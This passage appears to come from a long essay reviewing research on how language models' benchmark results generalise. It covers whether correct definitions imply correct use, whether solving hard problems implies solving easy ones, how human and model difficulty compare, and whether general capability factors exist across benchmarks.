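These averages combine subjects with very different failure rates. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generating examples was about 71% in game theory and 16% for psychological biases. One game theory task was to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs, never using the same number twice, so that it had exactly a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player could do better without another doing worse). A student could understand Pareto optimality and still get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but classified about 82% of the game theory examples correctly, so the extra conditions probably caused some of its failures. The overall figure for editing depends mainly on game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

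Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to a matched group of people who had defined the concepts correctly. They write that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and support this with examples they chose for that purpose. The examples make it plausible that models make some errors people wouldn't, but can't show how many errors people would make in total. Someone who can define an enthymeme (an argument with an unstated premise) may well miss one in a paragraph of prose. Models misclassified about 35% of the Reddit posts on average, but competent people could disagree about whether a stranger's complaint shows "naive cynicism". *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet either, and without a human group we can't tell how far this experiment did so. The LessWrong author guesses that people would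 do better than the models, which seems likely for haikus and rhymes.

The experiment also leaves open how much evidence a correct definition provides that a model can use the concept. To find out, we would have to compare a model's performance after correct and incorrect definitions, but only 13 of the 224 definitions were incorrect, too few for a reliable comparison.

### Wrong rules and random slips

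A model that gets some cases wrong may still have the right concept, just as someone who knows what a haiku is may miscount syllables. The definition of a potemkin doesn't allow for such slips, because it treats an interpretation as a function that always gives the same answer for the same case. Language models often answer the same case differently, since developers usually let their answers vary at random.

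Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether one definition was too short a test. In a simulation, they required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly. They counted the model as understanding the concept if it classified ten more examples correctly. Adding questions to the keystone set improved the results only modestly. If the models' misunderstandings had been few and structured, as in the haiku example, a few extra questions should have exposed most of them.

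However, random slips would produce much the same result. Suppose a model has the right rule but has a 28% chance of misclassifying each example, independent of the others. The probability that it classifies the next ten correctly is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%, no matter how many it has already classified correctly. The simulation therefore gives evidence against a small set of human-like misunderstandings, but it can't show whether the model has an erratic concept or applies the right one unreliably.

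Repeating each question would help show whether the model's errors are random slips or come from a wrong rule. If they are random slips, taking the majority of five answers would reduce an error rate of 28% to about 14%, and more repetitions would reduce it further. If the model has the wrong rule, the same errors would keep coming back. The difference matters to anyone who uses the model, because asking several times can correct only slips.

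The researchers also ran a test that needs no human marking. They asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own text in a separate conversation and asked whether it was an example. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, a rate the researchers doubled to get an incoherence score of 0.22. When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its two answers must be wrong, whatever the correct rule is. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 52% of game theory cases, which is no better than chance.

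The models trained to reason step by step were more consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini gave contradictory answers in 1.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models fail because of incoherence and not just mistaken concepts. This explanation fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely gave contradictory answers but misclassified 24% of the examples in the main experiment. DeepSeek-R1 may have been applying some wrong rules consistently. The examples it generated may also have been clearer, and so easier to judge, than the ones the researchers collected.

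The researchers also built an automatic test that works in any subject. When a model correctly answered a question from the benchmark MMLU, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and add a subtle error to a copy of each answer. The model then graded both versions. For example, after correctly answering a question about second cousins, Claude wrote a question about how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other's mother. It correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it.

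Across the nine models, 31% of the grades differed from the expected grade. Mancoridis and colleagues double this to 0.62 and call the result a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because the procedure doesn't count cases where a model wrongly approves its own wrong answer. But it is a lower bound only if every unexpected grade results from misunderstanding the concept. A model that approved every answer would accept all the altered ones and get half the grades wrong, giving it a rate of 1 however well it understood the subject. And if a model tried to add an error but left the answer correct, the procedure would count its later approval as a failure.

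This may explain a result that puzzled the LessWrong author. Reasoning models were much more consistent about their own examples but did no better on the automatic test, where o3-mini gave the wrong grade in 33% of cases. Finding a deliberately subtle error in a worked answer is a kind of proofreading, and a model could be bad at that even if it knows what a haiku is.

### Evidence from newer models

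The seven models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Several studies with different designs have found related gaps in newer models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that two models, one of them Claude Sonnet 4, could explain perfectly how to compare decimal numbers but did not compare them reliably. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4 compared 9.90 and 9.11 incorrectly, but it then used the same two numbers as an example in its explanation and correctly concluded that 9.90 was larger.

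The paper attributes this to separate internal pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out, but the models' answers alone can't establish that. A model that answers at once may instead be following the more familiar order of software versions and numbered chapters, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When it explains the method, it carries out the steps as it writes them. If this simpler explanation is right, the gap should shrink when models reason before answering, as it did for the uncommon codes discussed earlier.

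Reasoning doesn't remove every gap of this kind. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), reasoning models were given puzzles built around concepts such as "above and below". For each puzzle, they had to infer a rule from examples and apply it to ten test cases. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 63.48% overall. For every model, the share of puzzles on which it got at least X of the ten cases right fell steadily as X rose. A more likely explanation than occasional slips is that models often found a rule that worked for only some of the test cases. A model that had the right rule and slipped on 5% of cases would get at least eight of the ten right about 99% of the time, so the share would fall only as X neared ten. But these models had to find the rule for themselves, which is harder than using a concept they can already define.

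The strongest models seem to have a much smaller gap on a more practical task. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights in people's everyday lives. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how well the model understood the situation ("comprehension") and how well it reasoned about what the situation allowed ("capability"). All 15 models scored lower on capability than on comprehension, by 24% on average. The gap was 28% to 37% for the four weakest models, 12% to 13% for three strong ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, and 5% for the best, GPT-6.1-sol. The judge may have applied a stricter standard to capability, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap was much smaller for stronger models.

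The gap between explaining a concept and using it is a practical problem for researchers who now use language models in place of human subjects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a model may define metaphor correctly and still be bad at judging whether a text contains one. It says this happens frequently, citing Mancoridis and colleagues, whose results may overstate the problem for current models. Researchers who want a model to find metaphors can check this directly by testing it on a sample of texts that people have already labelled. Asking the model to define metaphor is a poor substitute, since even the models of 2024 could define almost everything they were asked about.

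## From hard problems to easy ones

We trust a prize-winning mathematician to add up a restaurant bill because we think of difficulty as a single ordering, in which anyone who can do something hard can also do everything easier. In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman made this idea precise. Questions form a Guttman scale if everyone who answers a question correctly also answers every easier one correctly. Four questions allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of right and wrong answers, but on a Guttman scale only five can occur: none right, only the easiest, the two easiest, the three easiest, or all four. Someone's total score then shows exactly which questions they got right.

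People fit this pattern only roughly. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) tested people on 200 puzzles, each giving three clues to one Dutch word. For example, "advocaat" is a lawyer, an alcoholic drink and the surname of a football coach. Two people attempted every puzzle and solved 99 and 122. Seven others divided the puzzles among themselves and solved 103. If we count the seven as one person, a perfect Guttman scale implies that all three solved the same 99 puzzles and failed the same 78. They actually solved the same 57 and failed the same 43. If their successes had been unrelated, we would expect about 31 and 19, so their results were a little under halfway from chance to a perfect scale. Puzzles like these depend on what each person happens to know. We would expect a closer fit in mathematics, where later skills build on earlier ones.

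Test designers often assume something weaker, such as the Rasch model:

P(right answer) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, used models of this kind to score 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. The Rasch model gives everyone the same ordering of questions but leaves room for luck. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a hard question has a 50% chance of solving it, and a 95% chance of solving a question three units easier. So even people who share one ordering will sometimes solve the hard question and miss the easy one.

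People often confuse the question of whether a language model that solves a hard problem also solves an easier version of it with the question of whether the same things are hard for models and for people. A model could solve every easier version of every problem it can solve, and still do worse on mazes than on algebra, which most people find harder.

### Easier versions of the same problem

In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called ConsisEval from 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In one pair, John has two houses with three bedrooms each. The easy question asks how many bedrooms there are, and the hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. GPT-4 wrote several harder versions of each easy question, and people chose the best one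 and corrected it. Each easy question had to require only some of the steps or knowledge needed for the hard one, so it was clear which was harder.

The researchers asked each model the same questions repeatedly to estimate its chance of success on each. If aᵢ is the easy question in pair i and bᵢ is the hard one, the consistency score is

P(easy correct | hard correct) = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ).

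The consistency score is the model's average accuracy on the easy questions, with more weight on pairs whose hard question it usually solves. Suppose that in one pair a model solves the easy question with probability 1.0 and the hard one with probability 0.9, and that in another pair the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. Its unweighted average on the easy questions is 0.80, but its consistency score is (0.90 + 0.06) / 1.0 = 0.96.

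GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, with 96.8% in mathematics, 91.8% in following instructions and 88.1% in programming. After solving a hard question, it would therefore fail the easier version about one time in 13. These scores have to be compared with the model's accuracy on all the easy questions, which averaged 88.6%. In mathematics, the model already solved 96.2% of the easy questions, so solving the hard version raised the probability of solving the easy one only to 96.8%. Success on a hard question was stronger evidence for Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, raising the probability from 34.3% to 57.9%, but the model would still fail the easy version about 42% of the time.

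Yang and colleagues wrote that people would theoretically score 100% if they were never careless, but they didn't test any people. That makes GPT-4's 92.2% hard to interpret, because its mistakes look a lot like carelessness. In one problem it used someone's dancing time from Thursday instead of Tuesday, and in another it started counting from day 1 instead of day 0. In a third, it reached the right answer but then took an unnecessary step because the question mentioned an irrelevant detail. Careful people make such mistakes too, though probably less often on questions this easy. Contamination may also have raised the score, because the easy questions came from public benchmarks.

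Unnecessary details still mislead newer models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam, which lowered the models' rate of correct answers by 12.6 percentage points on average. On questions that a model had solved at least half the time without the red herring, the rate fell by 21.4 points. A red herring adds no step to the solution, so someone who looked only at the steps would expect a model that solved the original question to solve the altered one. Examiners use red herrings because students can fall for them too.

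### Whether any questions are easy enough to be safe

Someone who uses a model for work may care less about matched pairs than about whether they can trust it below some level of difficulty. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a level in 32 models from three families. Their questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people they would expect to fail it, and asked it in 15 wordings.

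Almost all the models did worse as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to how well they would do. But the researchers found almost no range of difficulty in which the models made no mistakes. The one exception was easy science questions, on which GPT-4 was almost perfect. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% on the easiest questions. The researchers also found that a model that can add numbers of 50 digits or more may fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the question is "3913 + 92 =".

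The easiest questions in this study weren't trivial for people either. Unscrambling "efe" into a word has a difficulty of 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35. So we can't conclude that people have a safe range on this scale that models lack. The contrast with people is clearer in addition, since anyone who could reliably add 50-digit numbers would very rarely get 3,913 + 92 wrong.

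Some apparent mistakes on easy questions come from flaws in the benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked a set of simple benchmarks by hand and found that, on most of them, faulty questions or wrong answer keys caused most of the models' apparent mistakes. After the researchers removed the flawed questions, almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every benchmark.

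Later results suggest that safe ranges now exist in some subjects. Tan and colleagues gave models multiple-choice mathematics questions written for children, from recognising numbers to fractions, and both GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered every question kept for the comparison. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from medical, English and American college admission exams. Most models failed no more than 1.3% of the questions in the third of each exam that students found easiest. However, even the best model tested on the Dutch puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the wrong answer 4.7% of the time to puzzles that all three human solvers had got right.

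*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. It found no systematic relation between a task's difficulty and how well an agent handled small changes to it. Someone who gives an agent only easy tasks may get more of them done correctly, but can't assume that rewording a request will affect the results less than it would on hard tasks.

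### What people and models find hard

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, compared 521 people with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on puzzles that all of them could usually solve. The main part of the study used five kinds of puzzle, with 20 of each: combining four numbers to make 24, finding the shortest path through a maze, placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another, Minesweeper, and sudoku. Since there were few failures to compare, the researchers measured difficulty by the median time people took to reach a correct answer and the median number of reasoning tokens models used.

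Within each kind of puzzle, people and models largely agreed about which puzzles took more effort, with average correlations from 0.59 to 0.72. The models agreed with one another about as well, at 0.60 to 0.72. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and models fell to between −0.51 and −0.32. An example with invented figures shows how both results can be true:

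| Puzzle | Person's time (seconds) | Model's reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Arithmetic 2 | 60 | 300 |
| Arithmetic 3 | 70 | 400 |
| Maze 1 | 20 | 500 |
| Maze 2 | 30 | 600 |
| Maze 3 | 40 | 700 |

Among the arithmetic puzzles, the ones that take the person longer also take the model more reasoning, with a correlation of exactly 1. The same is true among the mazes. But every maze takes the person less time than any arithmetic puzzle and takes the model more reasoning, so the correlation across all six puzzles is about −0.54.

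Among the puzzles tested, arithmetic took people the most effort and every model the least, while mazes took models the most effort and people less than average. Someone who sees a model solve a hard maze can reasonably expect it to solve an easier one. But someone who expects a model to need more effort for arithmetic than for mazes, as people do, will be wrong. The negative correlation between people's effort and models' effort comes mainly from arithmetic and mazes, so it depends on which kinds of puzzle the researchers chose. It also concerns only effort, so it doesn't show that models fail at anything people find easy.

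The comparison with children measured failures and found nearly the opposite pattern. Tan and colleagues compared 22 models that can process images with the children on six tasks. Models, especially large ones, tended to do better on the tasks that children did better on. Within a single task, however, a question's difficulty for children was only weakly related to its difficulty for models.

This may be because a single task often contained different kinds of questions. The mathematics task included both addition and fractions, and children did relatively better than models on addition and relatively worse on fractions. In a task about recognising rotated shapes, people found flat shapes easier and models found solid ones easier. These tasks therefore resembled Wang and colleagues' pooled puzzles more than their puzzles separated by kind. The strongest models also made so few mistakes on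 some tasks that there was little variation to correlate, and six tasks are too few to estimate a correlation across tasks precisely.

How well a model's results match people's also depends on how developers trained it. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, had seven small models predict the output of short programs, including versions deliberately made hard to read, and compared their accuracy with earlier results from 50 computer science students on the same task. The correlation with the students' accuracy was 0.30 to 0.47 for the four reasoning models and at most 0.10 for the other three. One reasoning model, Phi-4 Mini, had the highest correlation but got only about 4% of the answers right, so a high correlation doesn't imply high accuracy. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

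On the Dutch word puzzles, models also tended to do better when more people had succeeded:

| Model | No human solver right | One right | Two right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 45.4% | 62.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

People and models may share this ordering partly because both produce common words more easily. The answer's frequency in Dutch newspapers correlated with success at 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. But Sol solved nearly three-quarters of the puzzles that all three people failed, so by 2026 people's failure on a puzzle did not mean that Sol would probably fail it too.

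*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combined studies of models that mark schoolchildren's short answers, found that how well human markers agreed about a question did not reliably predict how well a model would mark it. The researchers suggest that people disagree when the marking instructions are vague, while models have trouble with children's spelling. However, agreement between markers is only a rough measure of difficulty.

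Li and colleagues mainly studied whether models can predict what students find hard. They showed each model an exam question with its correct answer and asked how difficult students would find it. The predictions correlated with students' actual results at only 0.28 on average, and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1. The predictions measure what models know about students, not which questions the models themselves find hard. A teacher can know which questions her pupils will fail without finding them hard herself, and a model could find the same questions hard as students do without being able to identify them.

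In the same paper, the researchers estimated each question's difficulty for models from the models' right and wrong answers. Its correlation with difficulty for students ranged from 0.13 in medicine to 0.39 in mathematics. One reason for the low figure in medicine is that about three-quarters of the questions were easy enough for more than 90% of the models to answer. When nearly every model answers a question correctly, its difficulty ranking depends on a few stray mistakes.

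In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we use them without effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and still feels like hard work. If so, how hard a task seems to us depends on our evolutionary history as well as on the task itself.

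Some of these results fit the paradox. Models used the least reasoning on arithmetic and the most on mazes, and every model that Tan and colleagues tested scored close to chance on the rotated shapes. But models also do well at some tasks that feel effortless to people, such as understanding everyday sentences, presumably because people have written so many of them.

### GPT-6 Astra on research mathematics and simple games

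GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, looks at first like the clearest exception to the rule that success on hard problems implies success on easy ones. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that it scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported that the model scored 62.7% on a benchmark of small interactive games. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People have solved every game, though any one person might not solve them all.

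On the same day, the foundation reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same benchmark. The difference was in the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still read. The lower score came from the standard harness the foundation uses for every developer's models. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it has available at any moment.

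If the foundation had published only the lower score, many readers would have concluded that Astra lacked some basic ability to learn from experience. The higher score makes this unlikely, because changing the software around the model wouldn't have given it a new ability to work out rules. More likely, the standard harness made it hard for the model to keep track of what it had already discovered. Similarly, a person who fails at long multiplication in her head but succeeds with pencil and paper knows how to multiply.

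But the higher score doesn't make the lower one wrong. Most people can remember the last few minutes of a simple game without special software, and the model on its own seems to do this less well. Someone who wants to know how Astra will perform in a product should ask which harness the product resembles. The 62.7% is also fairer for comparing models from different companies, since all of them can use the standard harness.

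Before Astra, the exception was much larger. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Leading models could already solve difficult mathematics problems, so for several months their mathematical results were of little use in predicting their scores on these games. We can't tell from the scores whether later models improved because they became more capable in general or because developers trained them on similar games.

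### When a model fails at something easy

People also infer from a model's failure on an easy problem that it would fail harder ones. In 2024, many people saw chatbots miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" and concluded that chatbots couldn't really reason. If the problems formed a Guttman scale, this inference would be correct, because anyone who fails an easy question on such a scale must fail all the harder ones, but for a model, whether the inference holds depends on why the model failed.

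Letters are a special problem for most language models because of tokenization, the step that turns text into numbers. A separate program splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Common words often have a single token, while others are made up of several. For example, "strawberry" may become "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives three numbers and no letters. To count the r's, it has to have learned from its training text which letters each token contains. Someone who speaks a language fluently but has never seen it written is in a similar position. If she couldn't say how many r's were in a word, we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't count.

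Tokenization doesn't explain all failures with letters. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 39 combinations of model and settings on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the New York Times, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters. Between 94% and 98% of the combinations missed common words such as "data" and "loll", which 83% to 91% of human players had found, sometimes with the game's hints. But none ever gave a final answer containing a letter outside the permitted seven. The models could evidently check a word's letters but had difficulty thinking of the word. Tuck and Verma suggest that models overlook words whose spelling is unusual.

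Tokenization also can't easily explain why the models Dai and Fan tested lost count of long rows of the letter "a". Commas separated the letters, so each one probably had its own token. That failure is better evidence of a real weakness in counting, but it still isn't evidence of a weakness in mathematics generally.

When a child fails a test, psychologists consider whether she misunderstood the instructions or couldn't remember them before they conclude that she lacks the ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should take the same care with machines' failures, and that a fair comparison puts people and machines under similar constraints. For example, image programs confidently give wrong labels to some patterns that look meaningless to people. But the programs have to choose from a fixed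 list of labels, while people can say they see nothing. When Firestone and a colleague asked people to guess which label a program had chosen, people often guessed correctly.

Millière and Rathkopf apply this distinction to language models and name two opposite mistakes. "Auxiliary oversight" is overlooking an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question, and tokenization is often such an obstacle. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is denying that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people, for example by saying that Claude 3.5 Haiku can't add because it doesn't carry digits as schoolchildren do.

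By Bayes' rule, the same failure can be stronger evidence about a person's ability than about a model's. Suppose the odds that a test-taker is good at mathematics are 4 to 1, for people and models alike. Suppose also that people miscount the letters in a word 1% of the time if they are good at mathematics and 5% if they aren't. A miscount then multiplies the odds by 1/5, lowering the probability that the person is good at mathematics from 80% to 44%. If models miscount 30% of the time when they are good at mathematics and 40% when they aren't, a miscount multiplies the odds by only 3/4, lowering the probability from 80% to 75%. The figures are invented, but we learn little about a model's ability from a mistake that models make about equally often whether or not they have the ability.

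This argument could be used to excuse any failure, so anyone who blames an obstacle has to remove it and show that the model then succeeds. With "strawberry", they could put spaces between the letters so that each one gets its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the problem was spelling, and if it doesn't, the problem was probably counting. Astra's second score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of this kind. By contrast, before their main experiment, Tan and colleagues tried many ways of wording the tasks on several families of models, including worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. All the models in the main experiment still did little better than guessing on the rotated shapes. Trouble making out small images might still explain this, but the wording probably doesn't.

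Even an excusable failure matters to someone who needs that task done. A newspaper that wants a model to set its word puzzles has to know whether the model can find "data" among seven letters, and it can't infer that from the model's success in research mathematics.

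## From strength in one field to strength in others

We expect a strong physics student to cope with economics. For language models, this kind of inference works well for comparing one model with another. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models that have taken them. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's description of its analysis gives 15 benchmarks and reverses the last two figures, so it is unclear which is higher, but the gap is small either way.

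If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.68 between a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark means that whichever of two randomly chosen models does better on the first will also do better on the second about 75% of the time. The figure is about 80% for two benchmarks in the same category, but only about 63% for two people taking two mental tests whose scores correlate by 0.4. Strength in one field therefore seems to be better evidence of relative strength in another for models than for people. How far we can rely on this pattern depends on what causes the correlations.

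### Treating models as test-takers

Burnell and colleagues in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac in 2024, were the first to look for a general factor among language models, as psychologists do among people. In these studies, each model takes the place of a person and each benchmark that of a test.

The researcher first makes a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so she converts each score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that benchmark's average. She then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. Finally, she finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures the most variation among the models. If all the correlations are positive, every benchmark usually has a positive weight, and the component works like a general score.

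If k benchmarks all correlate with one another by r, the first component's share of the variation is

share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.71, the share is 77%. With five unrelated benchmarks, it would still be 20%, and chance correlations in a small sample would push it higher. Researchers therefore shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation, and repeat the calculation thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled data.

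Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They thought the scores were better described as achievement than as intelligence. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and the comparison with random data did not support adding a second. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reported the highest figure, 90%, but he had complete scores for only 19 models on five benchmarks.

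The choice of benchmarks affects these percentages. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for only about half of the variation. Epoch's benchmarks included video, computer games and office tasks, while Krakauer's five covered general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of mathematics. Epoch also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have affected the result.

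The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors. It combined a target of 85% of the variation with a common rule that keeps any factor accounting for more variation than an average task. The common rule tends to keep too many factors when the sample is small. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, it would have kept a second component of size 1.49, even though shuffled data produced second components larger than 1.92 one time in 20. So the eight factors are compatible with one strong general factor and several weak or accidental ones.

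In that study, two sets of factual questions, one on graduate-level science and one on trivia, belonged to different factors. A test of faithful summarising shared a factor with symbolic arithmetic, perhaps because both require exactness. If these groups are real, the fields that are closely related for models may not be the ones that schools group together.

### One number for every model

Epoch AI uses the correlations to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which assumes that

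score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the Rasch model with a separate slope for each benchmark. If the slope is 2, a model whose capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model half a unit below it scores 27%.

The formula can be used to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models connect them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They then checked whether capability predicted a measure separate from these scores, the length of task a model can complete, based on the time a person would need for it. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models with this measure. For the rest, capability accounted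 for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Single benchmarks accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data.

This is direct evidence that strength carries over, since a model's scores on a mixture of tests predicted how well it did on long tasks. But newer models are better at both, so much of the predictive success may come from distinguishing older models from newer ones. Ho and colleagues also say that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do. They adopted the assumption to see how well the simplest method would work.

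### Why scores rise together

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly even if the abilities behind them are unrelated. Suppose that models from 2022 average 20 on both a law benchmark and a chemistry benchmark, and that models from 2026 average 80 on both. Within each year, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10, and law scores are uncorrelated with chemistry scores. If we pool equal numbers of models from the two years, the correlation is 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9, because the newer models tend to score higher on both benchmarks.

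Epoch warns about this in its own figures. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

Krakauer removed the effect of date by calculating the trend in scores on each benchmark over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below it. The average correlation among his five benchmarks was still 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that were good for their time in one subject were therefore usually good for their time in the others.

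Size is another likely common cause. Developers train larger models on more text with more computing power, which improves their predictions of text on every subject. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from Oxford, examined 19 reasoning and language tasks on a public leaderboard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after the thesis removed the part of each score that a model's size could predict. On the same assumptions as before, if one of two models does better on one task, the chance that it also does better on another falls from about 73% to 67%.

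If size were the only common cause of the scores, it would, in Reichenbach's terms, screen off one score from another, and the correlation remaining after accounting for size would be about zero. It is not, so something else must also connect the tasks. This may be the developer's skill, or the amount or quality of the training text, which the number of parameters measures poorly. Some abilities may also help with many tasks.

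Someone choosing between a model from 2024 and one from 2026 doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the newer one will probably be better at most things. The explanation matters more to someone comparing two leading models released in the same month. She can't tell from the release dates which is better, and the two may be of similar size, so she has to rely on the weaker correlation between fields that remains.

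### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose while developers were all building larger models in much the same way, then fell as they began to specialise. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each. If the scores were shuffled, the first component's share would exceed the figure in the last column below only one time in 20.

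| Period | Models | First component's share | Exceeded by chance one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | too few models to test |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | too few models to test |

The rise depends on three early models, and the last part of the fall on four late ones. Even with seven models, shuffled scores give a first component of more than 64% one time in 20, so the 64% in the last period could easily be chance. The middle two periods both show a general factor, but with so few models, the difference between 92% and 80% could also be chance. Krakauer found a statistically significant turning point in early 2024, but he acknowledges that his test does not separate a change in how benchmarks are related from the general rise in scores.

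The correlation between benchmarks can also fall for a simpler reason. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between their scores shrink and depend more on stray mistakes and faulty questions. Newer benchmarks would avoid this problem, but few models have scores on both the old and the new ones.

Krakauer's evidence that models trade one ability for another is weaker than it looks. After he removed the general component from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that, once we set aside general capability, getting better at one thing means getting worse at another. But removing a component in which all five benchmarks have nearly equal weight is almost the same as comparing each score with the model's own average. A model that scores above its own average on some benchmarks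 must score below it on others. This alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, whatever the models were like.

### What distinguishes similar models

After accounting for the general component, Epoch AI found a second one, just large enough to distinguish from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their formula. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software bugs, and worse on a benchmark that uses images.

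Epoch AI uses this to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming doesn't seem to have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

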